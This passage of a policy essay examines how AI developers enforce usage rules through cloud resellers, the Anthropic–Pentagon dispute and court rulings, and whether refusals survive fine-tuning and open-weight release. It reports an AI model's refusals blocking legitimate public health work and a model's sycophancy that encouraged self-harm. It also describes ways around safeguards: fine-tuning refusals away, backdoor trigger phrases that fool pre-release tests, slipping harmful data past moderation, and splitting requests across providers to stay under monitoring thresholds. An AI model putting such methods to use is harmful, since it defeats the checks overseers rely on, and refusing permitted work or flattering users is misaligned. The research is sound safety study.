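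On 3 June 2026, AWS's documentation said that AWS might compile its classifiers' scores and share them with developers, without sharing any prompts. The current version, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, no longer mentions this. Under a similar arrangement with Google, Anthropic received data on how much each customer used Claude, but no content, to monitor compliance (Anthropic, 2024). The volume of use might expose a reseller, but it would not show whether the medicines app has a pharmacist checking its answers.

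### Special rules for the strongest models

Anthropic's 30-day logging rule for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similar models applies on every platform, and each cloud provider had to work out how to implement it. Amazon changed its approach on Bedrock twice in about four months.

Until Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock promised that no human would review prompts and that AWS wouldn't store them. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers could use the new model only after turning on a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed with AWS.

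The two companies also described the new rule differently. AWS told customers that their data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic's help page said that data retained through Bedrock would stay in AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, suggested that both statements could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read data that remained in Amazon's storage. It argued that the requirement had removed the reason to use Bedrock, since regulated companies had chosen it because the model's developer couldn't see what they did.

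That complaint is fair, but it also explains why Bedrock was a weak place to enforce a usage policy, because customers were paying for a service in which the developer could not see them.

AWS then reversed the arrangement. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that on 2 September AWS deleted the sentence in its service terms about transferring customers' content to Anthropic. By October it had introduced a new setting, under which AWS staff do any human review and nothing goes to the developer. The old setting still exists, but AWS says it doesn't share content with developers "today" under either setting. Anthropic's terms still give it the right to retain and review this traffic, but on Bedrock AWS seems to be doing that instead.

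One part of the rule is enforced automatically, whether or not anyone reads the contract. A customer who hasn't agreed to AWS's review gets an error message instead of an answer from Fable 5. The customer's administrators can also block the setting across the whole organisation, which prevents staff from using the model.

Before a team can use Fable 5 on Google Cloud, someone with authority to bind the organisation must accept Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for each project. Google may then store all prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days and search them with automated tools. Authorised staff can read them when necessary. Google searches for breaches of its own policies and of "any other contract terms such as use restrictions", which presumably include Anthropic's.

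In its August documentation, Google also requires Fable 5 customers to enable sharing this data with Anthropic. Anthropic says, as it did of Amazon, that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Securosis' explanation would fit here too. Google hasn't published a change like the one AWS made in September.

On Foundry, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so Anthropic can apply its rule directly. A Microsoft customer with zero data retention has to open a separate Azure subscription to use them. For the Mythos models, Anthropic tells customers to sign in with Microsoft's identity system instead of an API key, a password-like string that anyone who copies it can use. This makes it easier to tell which employee or program sent a request, though it relies on the customer to keep its staff list accurate.

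The three clouds seem to give Fable 5 to any firm that consents to monitoring, without vetting it. Anthropic limits Mythos to selected organisations. Its programme for verified security professionals isn't available on every cloud. Google's rules include a setting for the programme, with a note that Google Cloud doesn't support it, so a security firm that has passed Anthropic's checks must use Claude outside Google Cloud to get the looser safeguards.

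Customers who had done nothing wrong objected to the logging rule. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner who said that a large Dutch bank wouldn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how they handled data. Microsoft had the same worry and told its own employees not to use Fable 5 while it was selling the model to customers, the Free Press Journal reported. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Anthropic can keep content for up to two years, rather than 30 days, if classifiers flag it as breaking the usage policy.

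Anthropic's September retreat on data retention therefore also changed what the clouds do. AWS exempts eligible customers from storage until 31 December 2026, after which it will again keep their traffic for up to 30 days. Anthropic decides who is eligible, so in at least this respect it still controls, customer by customer, how closely Amazon monitors the use of Claude.

### Apps, resellers and aggregators

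The medicines app puts one more company between Anthropic and the person typing, and there can be several. A hospital might buy the app through a software vendor, which gets Claude from a cloud reseller, which buys it from Google.

Google has the most explicit rule on enforcing its terms through resellers. A company that resells Google's strongest models must impose equivalent duties on customers who haven't accepted Google's own terms, and must give Google the right to enforce those duties against them directly. This makes Google a third-party beneficiary, meaning it can enforce a contract it hasn't signed. The right is useful if Google learns who the customer is. Google also amended its terms in July 2026 to clarify how resellers should deal with abuse by such customers.

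Software vendors often do much less. IPsoft, which sells AI features to businesses, asks customers in its terms to follow the rules of the AI developers it relies on, and links to those rules. It adds that they may duplicate its own and that it is obliged to mention them. One link covers PaLM, a family of Google models that Gemini has since replaced. A customer could read all this and still not know which policy applied to a given answer.

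Some apps also arrange for the model's developer to keep no record of users' prompts. GitHub's Copilot, for example, is a widely used programming assistant that lets users choose between several companies' models. GitHub has a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, and Google doesn't log Copilot prompts for abuse monitoring. This protects the code of many honest programmers, but it also prevents Anthropic and Google from reviewing what a particular user asked last week. GitHub might be able to, since it runs the accounts.

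For the strongest models, Anthropic's terms override such agreements, apart from the temporary exemptions. Anthropic also says it is trying to support third-party products in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Snowflake and Cognition, which build Claude into their own products, welcomed the plan. However, it is awkward for an app with thousands of business customers, because Anthropic sends its alerts to its own customer, the app's maker, which may have to pass them on to the company whose employee caused them.

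Unlike apps, aggregators such as OpenRouter offer access to models as their whole product. Anthropic's Bedrock contract lets a customer build products on Claude for its own users but forbids reselling the service without approval. The medicines app is clearly a product, while a website with a text box, a choice of models and a monthly fee looks much more like resale. Many services fall somewhere in between.

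An app that answers questions about medicines has predictable traffic, so a request for help with a computer virus is easy to detect, but an aggregator's traffic could include anything. If the aggregator doesn't tell the cloud which user sent each request, the cloud has one enormous account with thousands of unrelated people behind it, and a ban would hit them all. OpenAI deals with this earlier by requiring such services to get approval. The developer could then ask an approved aggregator to pass along an anonymous code for each user, which would let it block one person without learning their name.

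### Cutting customers off

A developer can have a cloud provider switch off its model. Fable 5 was running on Amazon's computers when the US imposed export controls on 12 June, and AWS revoked access to it at Anthropic's request, InfoQ reported. Restoring access took more coordination. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own services first and promised to restore it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

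Cutting off a single customer for how it uses a service is harder, because someone first has to discover that use. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The following month Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and hadn't read the customer's content.

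This is good evidence that a cloud company can enforce its terms against a government customer, and do so without reading prompts. A developer with no access to Microsoft's accounts couldn't have made the same check. But journalists found the problem, and Microsoft acted after they published. Microsoft was also enforcing its own rules, so the case doesn't show how hard it would have tried if the unit had broken only the rules of another company whose model Microsoft sold.

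According to press reports, the Pentagon tried OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. Microsoft sold those models itself, under its own terms. If the reports are right, OpenAI's ban applied to customers who came to OpenAI directly but had little or no effect on a customer who got the same models from Microsoft.

The Pentagon could buy access under its own name, without a jailbreak or a false identity. The contracts for Claude would make this harder today, since customers on each of the three clouds agree to Anthropic's policy. Still, anyone who cites a developer's policy in a safety claim should specify whether it covers sales like Microsoft's.

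In August 2026, OpenAI decided to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, after SpaceX bought Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, giving about eleven weeks' notice, far more than a provider would give somebody it suspected of planning an attack. The announced reason was the change of owner, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats misuse. The proposed date also doesn't prove that a cut-off will hold.

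Cutting off an app also affects users who have broken no rule. Many programmers who had followed the rules used OpenAI's models through Cursor, and they would have to change their tools or their model. Rule-abiding patients would likewise be affected if Anthropic cut off the medicines app over a few abusive ones. The threat of a cutoff is therefore most believable when the app has few users or when its maker is responsible for the violation.

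Closing a customer's account might not stop it from using a developer's models. OpenAI's models are also available on Amazon Bedrock, so a company that lost its OpenAI account could try to buy them there, unless OpenAI's agreement with AWS lets it refuse a particular buyer. AWS has no published rule on whether it would honour another company's ban. When its own classifiers flag Bedrock traffic, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days.

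### Whether a second enforcer helps

The best argument for selling through clouds is that they know their customers as businesses. A cloud company has a billing history and a contact for each account, often has a sales team that visits, and can see what else the customer runs. A new shell company that buys only Claude, in very large amounts, ought to look odd to Amazon in a way it wouldn't to a developer that sells nothing else. This is an inference from the data the clouds hold, and none of the three publishes figures on how many bad customers it catches this way.

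A cloud provider can also make a stronger threat. If Anthropic suspends the medicines firm, the firm can switch to another company's model. AWS may suspend access to all of Bedrock, and Google may end a customer's access to Google Cloud services generally, which could include its databases and website. A firm that runs its whole business on Google Cloud will therefore probably respond when Google asks about suspicious prompts.

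The same dependence makes the cloud reluctant to use the threat. A large bank may pay Amazon far more for storage and computing than for Claude, and Amazon could lose all of that business by accusing the bank of misuse. Developers also earn money from use, so they face a similar conflict. But a cloud that enforces a developer's policy risks its own customer relationship to protect the developer's safety claim, and the developer would get most of the credit for a safe model.

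Selling through clouds also separates the people who understand the usage policy from those who hold the evidence of violations. Anthropic wrote the policy, and its staff see attempted misuse across all its direct customers. On Bedrock, an AWS reviewer has to decide whether a flagged conversation breaks that policy. This may work for the rules on hacking, because AWS has capable security staff and helped find the Fable 5 bypass in June. It is less promising for the requirement that a human review medical advice, because that review leaves no trace in the logs.

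Splitting the logs between companies has a further cost. Suppose each provider investigates an account after ten suspicious requests in a month. Someone who makes 36 such requests, nine through each of the three clouds and nine directly, never reaches the limit anywhere:

$$\frac{36}{4} = 9 < 10$$

The limit of ten is invented, and a real monitor would weigh how serious each request was. But Anthropic says good detection depends on connecting activity across time and accounts. At present, AWS connects activity on Bedrock, Google connects activity on Google Cloud, and Anthropic connects the rest.

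Anthropic's planned safeguards could repair part of this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers will get equivalent controls whether they buy directly or from a cloud. Anthropic would then look for the same patterns on all three clouds, under one set of rules. Anthropic hasn't said whether the system will compare traffic across customers, which is what the person with 36 requests would fear. Customers may not allow that comparison, since many chose this design to keep their data separate.

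For now, Foundry comes closest to what defenders of structured access had in mind, because Anthropic runs the model and reviews what its classifiers flag while Microsoft handles the sale. Bedrock offers customers more privacy, but Anthropic has to trust Amazon to notice abuse and act on it. That trust may be reasonable for an attack on a power grid, which Amazon wants to stop as much as anyone does. The medicines firm could skip its pharmacist's review on any of the three clouds, and a patient would probably be the first to notice.

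## When the customer is a government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, also got Claude through other companies' platforms. But it used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, on systems where Anthropic couldn't see prompts or block requests. The department has powers over its suppliers that no bank or hospital has, and in 2026 it used them against Anthropic in a dispute over two uses Anthropic had forbidden.

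### How the dispute began

U.S. defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the mostly undisputed history in its August 2026 ruling. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for this work. The military version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that it also allowed weapons development. Anthropic always kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

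In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but refused to give up two of them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was never written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

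On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The memo covered all developers, so Anthropic's two bans now conflicted with a general procurement rule.

An Anthropic executive's comment to a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad made the dispute worse. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said the executive had questioned whether the use was proper. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

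On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The two threats conflict, because the government would be treating Claude as essential after threatening to label its maker a security risk.

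Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal finding that Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk came on 3 March. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

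Michael had written the memo justifying the finding, and in it he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March he emailed Amodei, apparently with new contract language, and wrote "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued over them in two courts. The 2010 law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

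In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked the government's measures while the case went on, but in April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the finding under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

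In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. She also held that Anthropic didn't fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Judge Lin found this hard to believe, partly because officials were still discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model in sensitive work. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

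On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, Henderson argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the 2018 law's definition of a risk. That would put her on the majority's side of the main question, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

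The outcome depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage and similar hostile acts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a developer manipulates a model's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The developer's motive doesn't matter under the law. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", and that the manipulation was a "certainty" rather than a risk because Anthropic openly trains Claude this way.

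The two rulings can both stand because "adversary" implies hostility and "any person" doesn't. They are harder to reconcile on the First Amendment, since the D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim that Judge Lin had accepted.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the finding under the 2018 law remains in force and advises contractors to keep complying with it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* wrongly says the San Francisco injunction keeps the ban lifted. That injunction concerns the other designation.

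Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast, but they are reason not to treat the September ruling as final.

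### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's best argument is that the President and Congress, whom American voters elect, decide with the courts what the military may lawfully do. A company that adds its own rules takes over part of that decision, whatever its motives, and voters can't remove it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

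Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the argument more calmly. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

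Commanders also have a practical need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but it must have sounded absurd to anyone planning for an attack that leaves minutes to respond.

The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model's behaviour to match the company's moral views, whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin noted that the record didn't explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss such a change. The concern is reasonable for AI models in general, since nobody can fully determine a model's dispositions from its weights, but it is a weaker reason to single out the one supplier that had put its limits in writing.

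Anthropic agrees with much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he presented the two bans as advice from a manufacturer that knows how its product fails. That argument works well for autonomous weapons, because a maker can fairly say that its product isn't ready for a use, and the Pentagon could test the claim.

It works less well for surveillance, where Amodei objected partly to what the law allows. That is a disagreement about policy, and Thayer has a point that nobody elected Amodei to settle it. Still, "all lawful uses" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Much of the work is secret, so the government's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful, and outsiders can rarely check. The Pentagon's clause has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because both rely on the Pentagon to police itself.

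### What Anthropic could enforce

Anthropic might in principle have held the Pentagon to its limits by switching the model off remotely, relying on the contract, or training the model to refuse.

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable or alter the model in the middle of a war. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

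This was Anthropic's best evidence that it couldn't sabotage a military operation, but it also means that Anthropic couldn't have stopped a forbidden use even if it had known about one. By contrast, Anthropic was easily able to cut off Fable 5 in June. A developer that wants military customers now has a good reason to prove that it can't enforce its own rules.

The companies that ran the platforms had agreed to the contract clause, so Anthropic might have had to pursue a breach through them. It would also have had to learn of the breach. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, so whatever its executive knew about the Venezuela operation must have come from somewhere else. The executive's comment became part of the case against the company. The D.C. Circuit's opinion, as quoted by Asianet Newsable, describes alarm at the Pentagon and at the contractor supplying Claude, and doubts about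 whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working".

Enforcing a contract usually starts with asking how the customer is using the product. Developers that sell to the Pentagon now know that asking a similar question can count as evidence that they are unreliable.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon broke either ban while the clause applied, but outsiders had no way to check, so little evidence would be public even if it had. The Pentagon's months of trying to remove the clause may be better evidence that it mattered, since officials who planned to ignore it had little reason to make that effort. They may also have been fighting over the principle, which was the main subject of Hegseth's public statements. The clause no longer applies to any Pentagon work, because Anthropic is excluded and Hegseth's memo requires the opposite wording from everyone else.

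Of the three tools, only trained refusals still work on an isolated network, because they are part of the model and don't require the developer to see the conversation or intervene. The D.C. Circuit majority treated these refusals, together with Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates, as a means of control, and cited past occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. In the best-documented case, from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial model refused some of its prompts. The case shows that refusals can stop a government user, but these ones kept public health workers from doing their jobs, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

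Judge Lin had found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its military usage policy by technical means. She and the majority were mostly describing different things, though their findings seem to contradict each other. Training can make a model reluctant to do certain kinds of task, but Anthropic's two bans depend on facts that the model usually can't check.

An analyst might give Claude Gov a million phone records and ask which numbers call each other most often. Anthropic allowed this kind of work on foreign targets but banned it as mass surveillance if the phones belonged to Americans, and the records may not show whose phones they are. Similarly, a program might send the model drone footage with instructions to mark the vehicles. Whether a person reviews the result before anyone fires depends on software and procedures that the model has no access to. A model trained to refuse both requests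 would be useless for intelligence work that Anthropic permits, but one trained to accept both would enforce neither ban. Narayanan and Kapoor described the same problem with phishing emails, but here Anthropic can't fall back on monitoring the account over time.

Pentagon users could also keep rephrasing a refused request without consequences. On its own service, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks relies on detecting them and banning the people responsible, but it can do neither on Claude Gov. Refusals would probably stop a junior officer who asks for something plainly forbidden, but not an office with orders to get around them.

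Refusals are also rigid, because removing one means replacing the whole model, whereas Anthropic could grant an exception to a contract clause in a phone call. The majority's point about updates is weak too, because a replacement model reaches the Pentagon only if the Pentagon accepts it.

Anthropic still has some control because it can decline to sell newer models. News reports in the court record say that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos around April, while the government was defending its ban in court. If a customer wants a new model that much, the developer has some bargaining power, but withholding the new model wouldn't take back the one the customer already has.

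The September ruling also makes trained refusals legally risky. Under the majority's reading, building a limit into a model can be grounds for excluding its maker, even if the maker announces the limit and means well. The contract clause was easier for the Pentagon to remove than a trained refusal, but on this reasoning the refusal is more clearly manipulation because it changes what the product does.

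### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed to have secured the guarantees Anthropic couldn't get. OpenAI would limit the use of ChatGPT for unmanned killings and mass surveillance through its own usage constraints rather than protections written into the contract.

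In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his judgement isn't worth much on its own. OpenAI's arrangement could be stronger than Anthropic's. If OpenAI runs the servers and its classifiers check each request, it can block a forbidden use instead of relying on the customer to refrain. If the model runs on a network that OpenAI can't reach, the only protection left is the model's trained refusals, which have the same difficulty with phone records and drone footage.

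Amodei's complaint is stronger when a safeguard fails. If the contract bans a use, a Pentagon office that gets such a request past the safeguards is in breach, and the developer at least has a legal claim if it finds out. If the only limits are technical, the office may have broken no promise.

Altman doesn't seem to have wanted OpenAI to have a say over military operations. According to a partial transcript quoted by Techdirt, he told employees that they might think a strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela was bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". This is close to the government's position. It also leaves room for limits on a few kinds of use, as long as they don't depend on what OpenAI thinks of a particular mission. Amodei had likewise said that Anthropic never objected to particular operations.

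Under Hegseth's January memo, Google and every other developer that wants a Pentagon contract must accept "any lawful use" in the contract and build any limit it wants to keep into the technology. The September ruling puts those technical limits at risk too, since the majority's reasoning would also apply to OpenAI's safety layer if that layer blocked a lawful use. The Pentagon has no reason to act against a supplier whose safeguards it has accepted, but a later Secretary could decide differently.

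Refusing has been expensive, though Anthropic could afford it. In the San Francisco case, the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. In November it raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq, which Adevărul describes as the largest listing ever. A start-up with the Pentagon as its main customer would have risked going out of business by insisting on the same two restrictions. Trade groups for government contractors told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment, so some developers may decide never to ask for such limits.

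## Whether limits survive fine-tuning and open release

Trained refusals were the only technical limit that stayed in place when Claude Gov ran on a network Anthropic couldn't reach. Further training can undo such refusals. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, for example to teach it a company's style or a trade's vocabulary, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

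### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

In 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading example conversations. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how fine-tuning affected refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbade. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the share that got the worst grade.

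| What the researchers trained on | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no harmful content, designed to weaken refusals (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary public dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

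The starting figures vary because each test gave the model different standing instructions. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents.

The last row matters most for honest customers, because nobody in that test was trying to remove a safeguard and the model still became several times more likely to help with forbidden requests. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records could weaken the refusals without intending to or noticing. The developer's safety tests on the original model would then be weak evidence of how safe the firm's version is.

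OpenAI already screened the examples that customers uploaded but flagged none of the 100 harmful ones. The screening could have been much stricter, since GPT-4 flagged all 100 when the researchers asked it to judge them. But stricter screening means reading more of what customers upload, and it wouldn't have caught the examples in the third row, which passed every tool the researchers tried, including GPT-4.

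A provider can also mix its own safety examples into each customer's training data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut the share of worst-grade answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original model's 1.8%. With the ordinary Alpaca data, even 1,000 safety examples only cut the share from 31.8% to 22.1%.

Testing the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it doesn't depend on spotting bad data, but such a test could mislead. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose answers got the worst grade on 4.2% of the test requests, which looks nearly normal. When the same requests included a short phrase known only to the attacker, the figure was 63.3%.

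They told OpenAI about their results before publishing and expected that it might change its safeguards, so the percentages describe the safeguards in place at the time. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes later research in which attackers got harmful training past providers' moderation, for instance by mixing a small share of harmful data into harmless data. It also cites a 2025 paper by Davies and colleagues on the "fundamental limitations" of defences that check one item at a time. Users can exploit the same weakness by splitting a harmful task into harmless requests.

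Providers keep considerable control over the fine-tuned models they host. A customer who has trained the refusals away must still send every request through the provider's servers, where safety classifiers can block it and staff can close the account. Losing the refusals is therefore serious for a provider that relies mainly on them, but much less so for one whose classifiers are separate from the model. Shevlane hoped that developers could vet each proposed change, which looks too optimistic if vetting means reading the training data. He also expected them to monitor use, which they can still do after fine-tuning.

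### What disappears when the weights are public

Classifiers, account records and bans all depend on whoever hosts the model, so none of them carries over when someone else runs the weights. A developer can publish a classifier along with the model, but the user decides whether to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable.

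The only remaining limits are those the developer trained into the weights. Refusal training mostly changes whether a model will use its knowledge and leaves that knowledge in place, so removing the refusals takes far less work than teaching a model chemistry or programming. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

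A developer also can't take back an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

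They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them difficult. The important question is then how difficult it is, and for whom.

### Training a model to resist tampering

One approach is to train the model so that later fine-tuning fails to remove its limits. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues introduced Tamper Attack Resistance, which first scrambles the model's internal handling of dangerous knowledge, then strengthens that safeguard so that it should survive fine-tuning. They tested the method against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. With a similar method, Representation Noising, a model reportedly still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning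 on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the tests of both methods with the original code and models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times. They tested TAR with a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The original study had reported that two of the three attacks failed and that the third reached about 45%. In the rerun, the best of the five runs of each attack scored over 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

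The original results weren't wrong, since they fell within the range of the new ones. They were single draws from a process that depends partly on luck, and an attacker can draw again. If a safeguard defeats an attack four times out of five, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

Tamirisa and colleagues gave the average result across 28 attacks as their main figure, but that average is a poor measure of protection against someone who needs only the best attack.

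Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on data containing none of the dangerous material brought back most of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to have removed. The model can't have relearned it from that data, so TAR must have hidden it. Some of this knowledge was accessible in an early version of the TAR model even without fine-tuning. When the researchers put the exam questions in the model's usual chat format, its score rose from about 25% to over 45%. A later version fixed that but became oversensitive to ordinary biology questions.

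They recommend narrower claims about such methods, without concluding that the methods are worthless, and compare these claims with the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. One rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened. Similarly, a developer of an open-weight model could state the particular budget and set of attacks that the model withstands, which would be more useful than calling it tamper-resistant.

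TamperBench, a study by Hossain and colleagues, is the broadest test so far. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The team ran nine kinds of attack on each model and tried 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities poses little danger. After the most damaging attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests.

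The hardened models did little better than the rest. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only 0.18 on the general test even before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. A developer would be unlikely to release a model that scored so much lower. In a smaller trial, larger models were no safer, with the 32- and 70-billion-parameter versions reaching 0.86 and 0.93.

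The team had more encouraging results against a weak attack, with few training steps and only 2% harmful data, after tuning two of the defences to resist it. The best combination cut the harmful score from 0.56 to 0.07, though others helped much less. No defence stopped the full-strength attack. An attacker who holds the weights has no reason to use the weak attack, but a company that hosts fine-tuning can limit attackers to something much closer to it by capping the training and screening out most of the harmful data. These methods may therefore be more useful for hosted fine-tuning than for the open models they were mostly designed for.

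Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models refuse, and measured the damage at the end of an attack. Another benchmark, *TamperTest*, tracks a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning, which should better show how much effort each stage takes.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

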